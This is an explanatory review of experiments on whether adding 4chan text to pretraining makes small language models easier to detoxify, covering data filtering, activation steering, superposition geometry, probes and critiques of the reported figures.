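# Does toxic text in pretraining make a language model easier to detoxify? The controlled experiments

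## Toxic text in training data and the ways it is suppressed later

Language models learn to write from very large collections of text, much of it from the web, and some of that text is rude, hateful or abusive. Developers usually remove some of this toxic text before training, and after training they adjust the model so that it writes less toxic text, which is called detoxification. If they will detoxify a model anyway, should they still remove toxic text from its training data first?

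Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained a series of small models on clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with few rules. They then steered the models, which means they shifted the models' internal activity during writing to make the output less toxic. The models trained with 4chan text were more toxic than the clean model before steering and less toxic after it. This suggests that removing toxic text from the training data does not always help when toxicity will also be suppressed later, though one would expect the two precautions together to work better than one.

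### Training, and the filters that come before it

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the correct token more probable, and repeats this across the whole corpus. Current models are trained on enormous corpora; OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives in the manner of its training data, including the insults. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour, for instance by teaching it to answer questions politely.

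*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) measured how much toxic text was in the web corpus used to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and in an open replica of that corpus. About 4.3% of the documents in OpenAI's version counted as toxic, against 2.1% in the replica, even though OpenAI had used a blocklist of offensive Reddit communities when it gathered the pages.

Most filters for toxic text use web addresses, word lists or classifiers, according to *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024). Filtering by address takes the least computation, because the developer can drop a page without examining its text. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model of that name, describes a filter that removed roughly 1% of the data pool by discarding pages with banned words in their addresses. Such lists catch a good deal of pornography but little of the abuse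 on ordinary sites.

Word lists filter documents by their text, though crudely. The makers of C4, a widely used web corpus and the clean baseline for Li and colleagues, removed every document that contained any entry from a public list of "bad words", regardless of context. In one set of historical newspapers, Arnett and colleagues found many instances of the word "bitch", and every one referred to a dog or another animal. A less strict version removes a document only if too large a share of its words are profane. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a German-first model for phones, still uses this version, along with an address blocklist.

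Developers often filter training data by scoring each document for toxicity with a classifier and removing the highest-scoring ones. For *Apertus* (2025), a multilingual open model, developers trained classifiers for nine languages and removed the top-scoring 5% of documents in each. This rule removes the same share of documents however much toxic text a language contains. In this literature, "filtered" data therefore has a lower share of toxic text, but rarely none. Filters also remove harmless text, and they affect some kinds more than others. Arnett and colleagues cite evidence that blocking pornography also reduces the amount of text about LGBTQ+ people and in African American English.

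The largest developers publish less detail. OpenAI states that it filters training text for safety, and it lists keyword rules, classifiers and matching against known files among the measures it may use against illegal content. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for the model Claude Opus 5, lists filtering, scoring, moderation and blocking for the same purpose. Much abusive text is legal, and neither company reports what share of the remaining text is toxic, so outsiders cannot place these models on the scale that the controlled experiments use.

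### Two opposed expectations

The case for filtering starts with the fact that pretraining makes a model reproduce the patterns of its corpus. Gehman and colleagues showed this by giving GPT-2 a further round of pretraining on either toxic or non-toxic documents. They had each version of the model, including the original, write 25 short passages at a time with no prompt, and counted how often at least one was toxic. The chance was 33% for the original model, 93% after further training on toxic documents, and 9% after further training on non-toxic documents.

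*IF-GUIDE* (2025) presents a method that estimates which training tokens push a model towards toxic output and suppresses their influence during training. The method cut toxicity by up to ten times relative to an untreated model, and by up to three times relative to established post-training and controlled-generation methods. This is good evidence for intervening during training, but weaker evidence for deleting toxic text, because the model still sees the tokens whose influence is suppressed.

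The opposite expectation is that a model must be able to recognise toxic text in order to avoid it. If the corpus contains almost no toxic text, the model may form only an indistinct internal representation of toxicity, which would make toxicity harder for later methods to suppress. Some evidence that filtering weakens recognition existed before 2025. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering out toxic text made models generate less of it but also made them worse at identifying it. Fine-tuning reduced the effects of such data choices but did not eliminate them.

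Earlier studies found that post-training leaves the mechanism for toxic output in place and bypasses it. Li and colleagues also argue that if a model's knowledge of toxicity survives anyway, it may be better to make that knowledge precise. They compare the model to a speaker who gives offence out of ignorance. The comparison is limited, because someone who knows exactly what is offensive can also be more offensive, and a model that can detect toxic text won't necessarily avoid producing it.

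Both expectations can be true, because one is about the base model and the other is about the model after detoxification. Experiments are needed to determine whether the benefit of toxicity being easier to recognise outweighs the worse starting point.

Gehman and colleagues had already found that further training on non-toxic text helped a lot when GPT-2 wrote without a prompt, but less when it had to continue a toxic one. Over 25 attempts, the chance of at least one toxic continuation fell from 88% to 59% for toxic prompts, and from 48% to 23% for harmless ones. They asked whether a language model can ever fully "forget" toxic pretraining. They suggested that the model might have memorised toxic passages, or that toxic examples might be more salient and therefore harder to unlearn. Their experiment could not settle the question because every version of GPT-2 they tested had the same toxic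 pretraining. Answering it requires comparing models trained from scratch with and without the toxic text.

### How developers detoxify a trained model

Four methods recur in those experiments.

Prompting is the simplest way to suppress toxic output. The developer places an instruction before the text, without changing the model's weights. Li and colleagues instructed the model to produce respectful, unbiased output free of toxic content.

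Activation steering changes a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes for every token. The developer looks for a direction in the space of these numbers that separates toxic from non-toxic text, then pushes the activations towards the non-toxic side by an adjustable amount while the model writes. Li and colleagues used a version called inference-time intervention, which changes activations only in selected attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another.

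Supervised fine-tuning changes the model's weights by continuing training on examples of good answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, with one marked as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form, raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one without the separate reward model that older methods need.

The argument from recognition applies most directly to steering, which works only if toxicity has a usable direction inside the model. Fine-tuning does not explicitly require such a direction, so a benefit under steering is only weak evidence for the same benefit under fine-tuning, and the two methods need separate tests.

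### How researchers score toxicity, and its cost

Most of these studies measure toxicity with Perspective API, a free classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It scores short texts from 0 to 1, and researchers commonly use 0.5 as the threshold for toxicity. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 61 papers that used the classifier to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter their training data. They dispute that its scores are reliable enough for either use. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will end on December 31, 2026.

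Two datasets supply the prompts used to generate text for scoring. For RealToxicityPrompts, Gehman and colleagues took sentences from the open replica of GPT-2's corpus, 25,000 from each quarter of the Perspective scale, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. About 22,000 of the 100,000 prompts are toxic themselves, a far higher rate than on the web, so results on this dataset describe a stress test and overstate everyday behaviour. But when GPT-3, a much larger model than GPT-2, generated 25 continuations for each non-toxic prompt, half of those prompts produced at least one toxic continuation.

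For *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half of them toxic and half benign. About 98.2% contain no slurs or profanity, so a word list would miss most of the toxic ones. For a small part of the set, they guided GPT-3 towards sentences that a toxicity classifier would misjudge. Researchers can use the statements as prompts and score the toxicity of what a model writes next, where a higher score is worse, or test how well the model tells toxic statements from benign ones, where a higher score is better.

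Toxicity scores alone would reward a broken model. One that answers every prompt with a row of commas has a toxicity of almost zero. Li and colleagues therefore also report cross-entropy loss, the average prediction error on ordinary text. For a text of T tokens it is

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. With natural logarithms, a rise of 0.1 means that the model gives the correct token about a tenth less probability on average. If steering raises the loss, that rise is the price of the detoxification. It is a rough price, since it measures prediction of web text and says little about, for example, whether answers remain correct.

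### What "easier to detoxify" has to mean

Suppose a developer has two models, one trained on filtered text and one exposed to toxic text. Both start with a loss of 2.60. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 100, the filtered model starts at 40 and the exposed model at 60. The numbers here are invented. The table shows the filtered model under gentle and strong steering, then three possible results for the exposed model.

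| Model | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered, gentle steering | 40 | 30 | 2.70 |
| Filtered, strong steering | 40 | 15 | 3.10 |
| Exposed, large drop | 60 | 35 | 2.70 |
| Exposed, low toxicity at high loss | 60 | 20 | 3.10 |
| Exposed, low toxicity at low loss | 60 | 20 | 2.70 |

If the exposed model's toxicity falls from 60 to 35, the developer would have done better to filter. The fall is larger than the filtered model's at the same loss, both in points (25 against 10) and in percentage terms, but the exposed model is still the more toxic of the two. Filtering is also better if the exposed model reaches 20 at a loss of 3.10, because the filtered model reaches 15 at that loss. Of these three results, only a toxicity of 20 at a loss of 2.70 gives the developer a reason to choose the exposed model.

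One model is easier to detoxify than another if the same method brings it to a lower toxicity under the same limit on loss. Let T(c) be the lowest toxicity that a method can reach on a given model while keeping the loss at or below c. The exposed model is easier to detoxify at c when its T(c) is lower than the filtered model's. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) frame the task similarly in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, where the goal is to reduce expected toxicity while preserving text quality. They plot each method's toxicity against a fluency measure derived from the same kind of prediction error.

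Under this definition, a model can have an advantage at one level of loss but not at another, or with steering but not with DPO. The level of the loss matters as well as its rise during detoxification, because toxic text in pretraining may already have changed the loss beforehand. In practice, researchers try a handful of settings and the losses seldom match exactly, so the comparison depends partly on judgement.

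### Four ways to vary the training data

Experiments on this question also differ in how they change the corpus. Li and colleagues add toxic text to a fixed amount of clean text, so the models trained on the toxic text see as much clean text as the others, but more text overall.

Filtering by score instead starts with a natural corpus and removes the documents that a classifier rates as most toxic, which is close to what developers do. The classifier's mistakes also affect the result. If the model trained on the filtered corpus is weaker, the loss of harmless documents may be the reason.

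Rewriting keeps the document and changes its wording. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to find toxic spans in a corpus and rewrite them while preserving their meaning. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) reports that a sufficiently trained general model can do this without special training on toxic data. If the rewriting is faithful, a model trained on the rewritten text still gets the surrounding information without the abuse.

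The last design removes a whole subject, for instance everything about making biological weapons. It aims to keep the model from learning the subject, so tone hardly matters. Removal is more likely to work for dangerous knowledge than for rudeness, even if Li and colleagues are right about 4chan, because a model can assemble an insult from words it learned in clean text but cannot easily write out a laboratory procedure that its corpus never described.

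## Why more toxic text might help: the toy model and the probes

Li and colleagues attribute the advantage of their 4chan-trained models to the way a network stores concepts. A language model represents many properties of a text at once, such as whether it is in French, about football or insulting. Researchers call these properties features, and often find that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The further the activations lie along the "insulting" direction, the more strongly the model represents an insult.

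A space with M dimensions has room for only M directions at right angles. If a model represents more features than that, some directions have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was active only 10% of the time, the network kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Overlap does little harm if the overlapping features rarely occur together.

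The more common a feature is, the more room it gets. Elhage and colleagues took five equally important features and varied the frequency of one. The other features' directions moved away from it as it became more common and closer as it became rarer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the network stopped representing it. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) found a similar pattern with a thousand or more features. The most frequent ones lay nearly at right angles to each other, and the rarer ones overlapped more.

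On this account, because toxicity is rare in a filtered corpus, its direction should overlap with those of more common, unrelated concepts. Steering against toxicity would then change those concepts too. Let h be the model's activations, and let vᵢ be the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1. Steering away from feature i by an amount a replaces h with h − a·vᵢ. If later layers read feature j as h·vⱼ, that reading changes by −a(vᵢ·vⱼ). The dot product vᵢ·vⱼ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. Each unit of steering against toxicity therefore removes 0.8 units of the other feature when the cosine is 0.8, but only 0.1 units when it is 0.1. If the toxicity direction overlapped less with the others, a developer could steer more strongly before the loss on ordinary text rose too far.

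### Entanglement and its lower limit

Li and colleagues measure this overlap by a feature's entanglement, which is its largest absolute cosine with any other feature:

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

The measure uses the absolute value because pushing away from one direction means pushing towards its opposite, so opposite directions interfere too. It takes the maximum, so a single close neighbour is enough to make a feature highly entangled.

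When N directions share M dimensions and N is larger than M, they cannot all have low entanglement. The Welch bound, a result from signal theory, gives the limit:

largest Eᵢ ≥ √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M))

For three directions in a plane, the limit is √(1/4) = 0.5. Three lines at 60 degrees to each other reach it, each with an entanglement of 0.5. One feature can be less entangled if the others are more entangled. For example, if the first line is at 0 degrees and the other two are at 80 and 100, the first has an entanglement of 0.17, but the other two have 0.94, and the average rises to 0.68.

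The toy networks that Li and colleagues trained have 12 features and 4 dimensions, which gives √(8/44), or about 0.43. They present this number as the lowest possible *average* entanglement, and they derive it directly from the bound on the largest. That step does not work as written, because a set of numbers can have a large maximum and a small average. The conclusion is still correct. A stronger form of the Welch bound says that the squared cosines, summed over all ordered pairs, come to at least N(N − M)/M. The cosine between features i and j can exceed neither Eᵢ nor Eⱼ in size, so its square is at most Eᵢ·Eⱼ. Writing Ē for the average entanglement,

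N(N − M)/M ≤ Σ (vᵢ·vⱼ)² ≤ Σ EᵢEⱼ ≤ N(N − 1)Ē²

where both sums run over all pairs with i ≠ j. The last step holds because, for a fixed average, the sum of products is greatest when all the Eᵢ are equal. Dividing by N(N − 1) and taking the square root gives the same limit for Ē.

Twelve directions in four dimensions cannot reach 0.43. Reaching it requires every pair to overlap equally, and as Liu and colleagues point out, that is possible for at most M(M + 1)/2 directions in M dimensions, which is 10 here. Beyond that number, the largest overlap must be at least 1/√M, or 0.5, according to the orthoplex bound described in *The core of a Grassmannian frame* (2022). The correction matters little because the trained networks ended up well above both values.

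### The Markov-chain experiment

Li and colleagues generated artificial text from three cyclic Markov chains to test whether more data lowers a feature's entanglement. Each chain steps through the same four symbols in its own order. One might run A, B, C, D and back to A, while another runs A, C, B, D. The network therefore needs earlier symbols to tell which chain produced the current one. Each chain yields four distinct sequences, and Li and colleagues count each one as a feature, for a total of 12.

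Li and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with four layers and a residual stream of four numbers, the running list that every layer reads and adds to. Across datasets, they varied how much data one chain supplied as a percentage of what each of the others supplied. They trained ten networks per dataset from different random seeds. They found the feature directions with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the network's activations. They trained the probes on combinations of a feature and the last symbol, then averaged the directions over the symbols.

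As the under-represented chain supplied more data, the entanglement of its features dropped sharply and approached that of the other features, about 0.8. This is good evidence for the first step in the argument, because the researchers controlled the amount of data directly and repeated the training many times.

The toy model is weaker evidence about toxicity in a real model. The entanglement of rare features fell toward that of common features but not below it, so the toy model gives a reason to add toxic text only while toxicity is under-represented. It doesn't show how to tell when a web corpus has enough toxic text that this no longer applies. Li and colleagues report no steering of the toy networks, so only the geometry supports the claim that lower entanglement means fewer side effects.

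The level of 0.8 is also odd because it is nearly twice the theoretical minimum. One possible reason is that each artificial text comes from a single sequence, so two features never occur together. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks tended to place mutually exclusive features in opposite directions. Such a pair has an entanglement of 1 no matter how much room there is. If that happened here, part of the measured overlap is not due to crowding.

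Real models also have far more dimensions in which to keep concepts apart. Liu and colleagues examined the output layers of four families of language models. These layers contain one vector per token, and the average squared overlap between vectors was roughly 1/M, where M is the model's width. Li and colleagues give the width of their 1B models as 1,024, which would put a typical overlap at about 0.03. Token vectors aren't concepts, though, and the average is a poor guide to the overlap between closest neighbours. But if toxicity does have a close neighbour in such a model, that may well be because the two occur together in text, as abuse and the names of minority groups do. Adding text from 4chan wouldn't obviously weaken that association and might strengthen it.

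### Probes on the 1B models

For the real models, Li and colleagues measured how easily a classifier can detect toxicity from the activations, instead of measuring overlap. They compared a model trained only on clean web text with one whose training data was 25% 4chan. Each model has 24 layers with 16 attention heads per layer, or 384 heads in total. They ran 8,960 ToxiGen texts through both models and recorded each head's activations at the last token. For every head, they trained a separate linear probe to predict whether human annotators had rated the text toxic. They trained the probes on four fifths of the texts and measured accuracy on the rest, about 1,800.

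Exposure to toxic text raised the probes' average accuracy by about one percentage point (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18, p = 0.0002). The paper gives no unit for the interval, but it must be percentage points because accuracies between 0 and 1 cannot differ by 1.18. The interval is also narrower than the p-value implies, with a midpoint about seven standard errors from zero, so the two figures probably come from different tests.

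Neither figure shows how much the result would vary if the models were retrained, because the statistics treat heads as the sample and all the heads in a model share one training run. The exposed model had also trained on more text, about 25.7 billion tokens against 20.1 billion, so some of the gain could come from longer training. A control trained on the same amount of extra clean text would separate the two explanations.

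Li and colleagues emphasize the shape of the distribution more than its average. The exposed model had more high-accuracy heads. Their steering method changes only 30 heads and works best on heads where toxicity is easy to read, so a small average gain could hide a large gain in those 30. They show the longer tail in a plot, but their argument depends on how much more accurate the best 30 heads became, which they do not report.

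In their abstract, Li and colleagues describe toxicity in the 1B models as "less entangled" when the toxic share is higher, but the probes do not measure entanglement. Probe accuracy shows how well one direction separates toxic from non-toxic text, while entanglement depends on the angle between that direction and the directions of other features. An accurate toxicity probe could still point almost the same way as a probe for anger or for mentions of religion. Training probes for several such concepts in both models and comparing their cosines with the toxicity probe would test the claim.

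### The tokens nearest to the toxicity direction

Li and colleagues also looked at which words the toxicity direction is closest to. A language model chooses its next token by comparing its final activations with the output layer's vectors, one for each token in the vocabulary. Researchers can compare a direction inside the model with the same vectors. This is related to the "logit lens", which applies the output layer to activations from earlier layers to see which words they already make likely.

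For this test they trained new probes on the residual stream of every layer, using Jigsaw's 2018 dataset of labelled comments instead of ToxiGen. They then took the most accurate probe from each model and listed the 50 tokens closest to its direction. By their count, about 6 of the tokens were toxic for the clean model and about 11 for the exposed one.

The difference fits the hypothesis but is weak evidence for it. If the tokens were independent draws, a gap of five in fifty would arise by chance fairly often. The count also depends on judgement, and Li and colleagues do not mark which tokens they counted. The clean model's list includes "hate" and "fool", and the exposed model's list includes "stupid" and "worst". Both lists also include names of groups, such as "Gay" in the clean model's and "Jews" in the exposed model's. A direction close to the name of a targeted group may partly track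 who a text is about, and steering against it could suppress harmless mentions of that group. Most tokens on both lists, such as "lava" and "nearby", have no evident link to toxicity.

### Data frequency and linear representations of facts

Work on facts gives better evidence that frequency shapes a model's internal directions. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied about two dozen relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. Each relation links a subject to an object. In "Miles Davis plays the trumpet", Miles Davis is the subject and the trumpet is the object. A model computes the object from the subject through many nonlinear steps, but for some relations a single linear map approximates the whole computation as o ≈ Ws + b, where s is the model's internal representation of the subject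 and o is its representation of the object. Merullo and colleagues estimated W and b for each relation from eight examples.

They scored each map by how often edits made with it succeeded. In one edit, they changed the representation of Miles Davis to try to make the model predict "guitar". This makes their study more relevant to steering than one based on probe accuracy alone, because the score measures control over the model's output.

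The success of the edits correlated strongly (r = 0.82) with how often subject and object appeared together in the pretraining data, and less with how often the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59) appeared alone. Relations became almost perfectly linear once their subject-object pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, whose intermediate checkpoints are public, how early in training a relation reached the threshold made no difference. A model can also know a relation without having a linear map for it. After seeing a few examples, OLMo-7B correctly answered 84% of questions about a rare relation, between stars and their constellations, but edits succeeded only 44% of the time.

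The study therefore provides independent support for the idea that more data produces representations that are easier to control. But it is correlational, and common relations may differ from rare ones in other ways, such as being simpler. Toxicity also differs from facts because it has no fixed subject and object and can appear in almost any wording.

The thresholds also complicate Li and colleagues' theory. A few thousand occurrences is very little in a corpus of 20 billion tokens. If only one token in ten thousand of the clean text belonged to an abusive passage, the model would still have seen two million such tokens. If toxicity behaves like a factual relation, the clean model may already have had enough examples to form a usable direction. That would fit the gain of only one point in average probe accuracy.

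### From reading toxicity to changing it

Even a large gain in probe accuracy would not prove that a model is easier to steer. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, with truthfulness and sentiment as the concepts. They compared a range of directions given by

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the average activations of the two classes of text, Σ describes how much texts within one class vary, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the formula gives little weight to directions in which texts of the same class vary widely, since that variation blurs the boundary between the classes, but as λ grows, the result approaches Δμ. Sadeghi and Becker compared all the directions at the same side effect, measured as the average change in the model's predictions on neutral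 sentences.

Steering worked best at larger values of λ than probing did. In 59 of the 60 combinations of model, layer and concept tested, the best direction for steering was at least as close to Δμ as the best direction for probing. A probe can succeed by using any signal that accompanies a concept, whether or not the model's later layers use it to produce words.

However, this result is about directions within one model, while the argument about 4chan compares different models. That argument requires only the weaker claim that a concept is usually easier to steer where it is easier to read. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*. They found that simple measures of how well two classes separate correlate strongly with how well steering works, even after controlling for layer and dataset. In a synthetic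 test with overlapping features, better separation was also associated with a more accurate estimate of the true feature direction. This suggests that toxic text could also help researchers find a better direction to steer along, even if the overlap between features stays the same.

*How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined checkpoints saved during the training of several models, including Crystal and Amber. Steering Crystal towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training. Crystal already had the concept well before then, since prompts could make it express anger. Steering began to work as anger became easier to separate linearly from other content.

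*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) suggests that steering success depends on how a concept can be read from a model's activations. Across 24 concepts in five models, steering worked best where the model's own output layer, applied to intermediate activations, gave the right answer (correlations of 0.86 to 0.91). At a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a nonlinear probe recovered over 70% of the answers in each of five tasks, but the output layer recovered none, and steering there had no effect. By this standard, Li and colleagues' word lists are more relevant to steering than their probe accuracies, even though the lists are the weaker measurement. However, Billa tested only tasks with one-word answers, so the finding may not extend to toxicity.

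Results from the 1B models suggest that readability may not be the whole explanation. When Li and colleagues asked these models whether ToxiGen statements were toxic, accuracy kept improving as the toxic share rose to 25%, but toxicity after steering was lowest at 10% and then rose. If easier recognition were all that mattered, the 25% model should have been the easiest to detoxify. Perhaps the benefit levels off while the model's underlying tendency to write toxic text keeps growing. Li and colleagues ran the probes only at 0% and 25%, so they cannot tell whether the internal representation also stops improving at around 10%. Probing the models in between would settle that without any new training.

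## The Olmo-1B runs with 0 to 25 percent 4chan text

Li and colleagues trained all their real models from scratch using OLMo-1B, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, on six mixtures of text. Every mixture contained the same clean text, about 20.1 billion tokens from C4, plus 4chan text in amounts they label 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%. They trained on each mixture twice, from different random seeds, for a total of twelve models. They describe 25% as exaggerated and don't recommend it, but went that high to make sure the range included the best share, if there was one.

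### What C4 contains

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) built C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, by applying simple rules to the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. The rules kept only lines that had at least three words and ended in a punctuation mark such as a period or question mark. They dropped pages that had fewer than five sentences or contained a curly bracket (a sign of computer code), placeholder text, or any entry from the "bad words" list. They also removed repeated passages and any page that a language detector did not rate as at least 99% likely to be English.

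The result is mostly edited prose. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) counted 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens, so the Olmo-1B runs used roughly an eighth of the corpus. The largest single source is Google's patent site, and Wikipedia and newspapers also rank high. Dodge and colleagues also found that the word list had removed about 30 million documents and a fifth of the tokens. In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, law or politics. The list removed 42% of the documents in African American English, compared with 6.2% of those in white-aligned English.

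Li and colleagues call C4 "completely clean" and, a few lines later, "(almost) pure". The second description is closer, but how clean C4 is depends on what one counts. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), an audit of ten corpora, found at least one toxic sentence in 5.75% of C4's documents using a classifier, but in only 0.01% using a list of toxic terms. For OpenWebText, the open replica of GPT-2's corpus, the figures were 16.47% and 13.8%, respectively. Offensive terms that don't refer to minorities occur 47 times in all of C4 and 3.55 million times in OpenWebText, which is about a twentieth of the size.

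So the 0% model was trained on some hostile prose but almost no swearing. This is an unusual baseline, because most web corpora keep a fair amount of coarse language. Part of what 4chan adds here is vocabulary that those corpora already contain, so the advantage of adding toxic text could well be smaller for a developer with a milder filter.

C4 contains some 4chan text, but far too little to matter here. A Washington Post analysis of the corpus, reported by Gizmodo, ranked 4chan 484,297th among websites by amount of text.

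### What the 4chan text contains

The toxic text comes from one 4chan board, "Politically Incorrect" or /pol/. *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) presents an archive of 134.5 million posts from the board, in about 3.4 million threads, from June 2016 to November 2019. 4chan deletes old threads, but its volunteer moderators remove little. The posts are about elections, race, religion, immigration and women, and are written in the board's own slang. The ten most mentioned names include Trump, Jews and Israel.

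Papasavva and colleagues ran every 4chan post with text through Perspective API, and only 37% scored above 0.5 for toxicity. By this measure, Li and colleagues are wrong to treat the text as "(almost) completely toxic". The share is still far higher than in ordinary training text. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the report on DeepMind's model Gopher, applied the same threshold to short passages from Gopher's training mixture, which includes C4, and found 0.8% above it.

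If toxic posts are about as long as the rest, a mixture with 10% 4chan text is closer to 4% toxic by Perspective's standard. The classifier probably misses some of the hatred on /pol/, since users have coded ways of expressing it. Even so, the percentages in this experiment describe where the text came from, so they are not comparable with shares that other researchers measure with a classifier.

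### How much text is 25%?

Li and colleagues give a range of 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens for the whole set of models, which doesn't quite fit their percentages. If the clean text stays fixed at 20.1 billion tokens, it makes up 75% of the total when 4chan makes up 25%, so the total should be 20.1/0.75, or 26.8 billion tokens. With the reported total of 25.7 billion, only 5.6 billion tokens would be 4chan text, about 22% of the total.

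The percentages don't fit as percentages of the clean text either, because 5.6 billion is 28% of 20.1 billion. The toy experiment does calculate its percentages this way, relative to the other chains' data. The table shows how much 4chan text each label would imply, in billions of tokens.

| Label | As a share of all text | Relative to the clean text |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 2.0 |
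| 15% | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 20% | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 25% | 6.7 | 5.0 |

Li and colleagues may have measured the shares in characters, relative to the clean text. Slang and misspellings tend to break into more tokens than edited prose, and about 11% more tokens per character would turn 25% into 28%. Alternatively, they may have run out of 4chan text, since about 131 million of the posts contain text and 5.6 billion tokens is about 43 per post. Both explanations are guesses. The discrepancy hardly matters for the 10% model, which they use for most of their comparisons, because it has between 2.0 and 2.2 billion tokens of 4chan text on either reading.

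### The size of the models

The discrepancy in the architecture is larger. *OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) lists 16 layers and a width of 2,048 for the published OLMo-1B, while Li and colleagues give 24 layers and a width of 1,024. Both designs have 16 attention heads per layer.

These are models of quite different sizes. A layer of this design has about 16d² weights, where d is the width, and the vocabulary adds 50,304 × d weights once or twice, depending on whether the input and output layers share them. This gives

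- 24 layers at width 1,024: about 0.40 billion + 0.05 to 0.10 billion ≈ 0.5 billion
- 16 layers at width 2,048: about 1.07 billion + 0.10 to 0.21 billion ≈ 1.2 to 1.3 billion

The formula matches the parameter counts in *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), which trained OLMo models at several widths. Its 16-layer models have 371 million parameters at width 1,024 and 1.28 billion at width 2,048.

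Either the description is wrong, or the "1B" models have less than half the parameters that their name suggests. Comparisons among the twelve models are valid either way if they all share one architecture, but the details of the probing and steering change. The published design has 256 attention heads and the stated one has 384, so steering 30 heads would affect 12% of them in the published design and 8% in the stated one. The discrepancy also matters for extrapolating from these models to larger ones. The configuration file of any one of the models would show which design was used.

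### Results before detoxification

Each model was small and trained only briefly. Groeneveld and colleagues trained the published OLMo-1B on 2 trillion tokens, about a hundred times as many as Li and colleagues used for their clean model. The tests of general ability below therefore compare weak models with one another.

Li and colleagues tested the models on eight standard benchmarks, mostly of common sense and elementary science, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question in 57 subjects. For one of the MMLU comparisons, they used checkpoints trained on the same number of tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent and also shows BoolQ, one of the eight benchmarks, separately.

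| 4chan share | Mean of eight benchmarks | BoolQ | MMLU at equal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52 | 58 | 31.2 |
| 5% | 52 | 56 | 31.5 |
| 10% | 51 | 50 | 32.1 |
| 15% | 51 | 54 | 32.4 |
| 20% | 52 | 57 | 32.8 |
| 25% | 51 | 55 | 31.4 |

The mean of the eight benchmarks barely changes across the mixtures, and the small change comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which these models score little better than chance. Without BoolQ, the mean is 51% for every mixture. The models were also close to guessing on two other benchmarks, the harder set of science questions (25% or 26%, with four options) and Winogrande (51% to 53%, with two). The remaining five could have shown real damage. The published OLMo-1B averages 60.4% on the same eight benchmarks, so better training can raise the scores. Billions of tokens from 4chan seem to have had no noticeable effect on these models, good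 or bad.

The MMLU results are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues suggest in their main text that a moderate amount of toxic text can improve general ability, perhaps through more varied language, but in their appendix they describe the equal-token scores as showing minimal impact. Those scores rise steadily by a total of 1.6 points as the share of 4chan text increases to 20%, then lose most of that gain at 25%. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so random variation in the choice of questions gives each score an error of roughly 0.4 points, which is smaller than the 1.6-point rise. The table gives no spread between seeds, so we don't know how much a score would shift if the same mixture were trained again.

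Random guessing on MMLU scores 25%, and models of this size stay close to that however long they train. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) compared two versions of OLMo-2-1B, a later model in the same family. The one trained on 210 billion tokens scored 27.8%, and the one trained on 4 trillion scored 26.9%, although the average over 16 benchmarks rose from 43.0% to 45.8%. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for such tests, reports 33.4% for the original OLMo-1B, hardly more than Li and colleagues' models reached on a hundredth of the text. Since nineteen times as much training did not improve the score, MMLU is a poor way to detect whether a few billion posts help or harm a model of this size.

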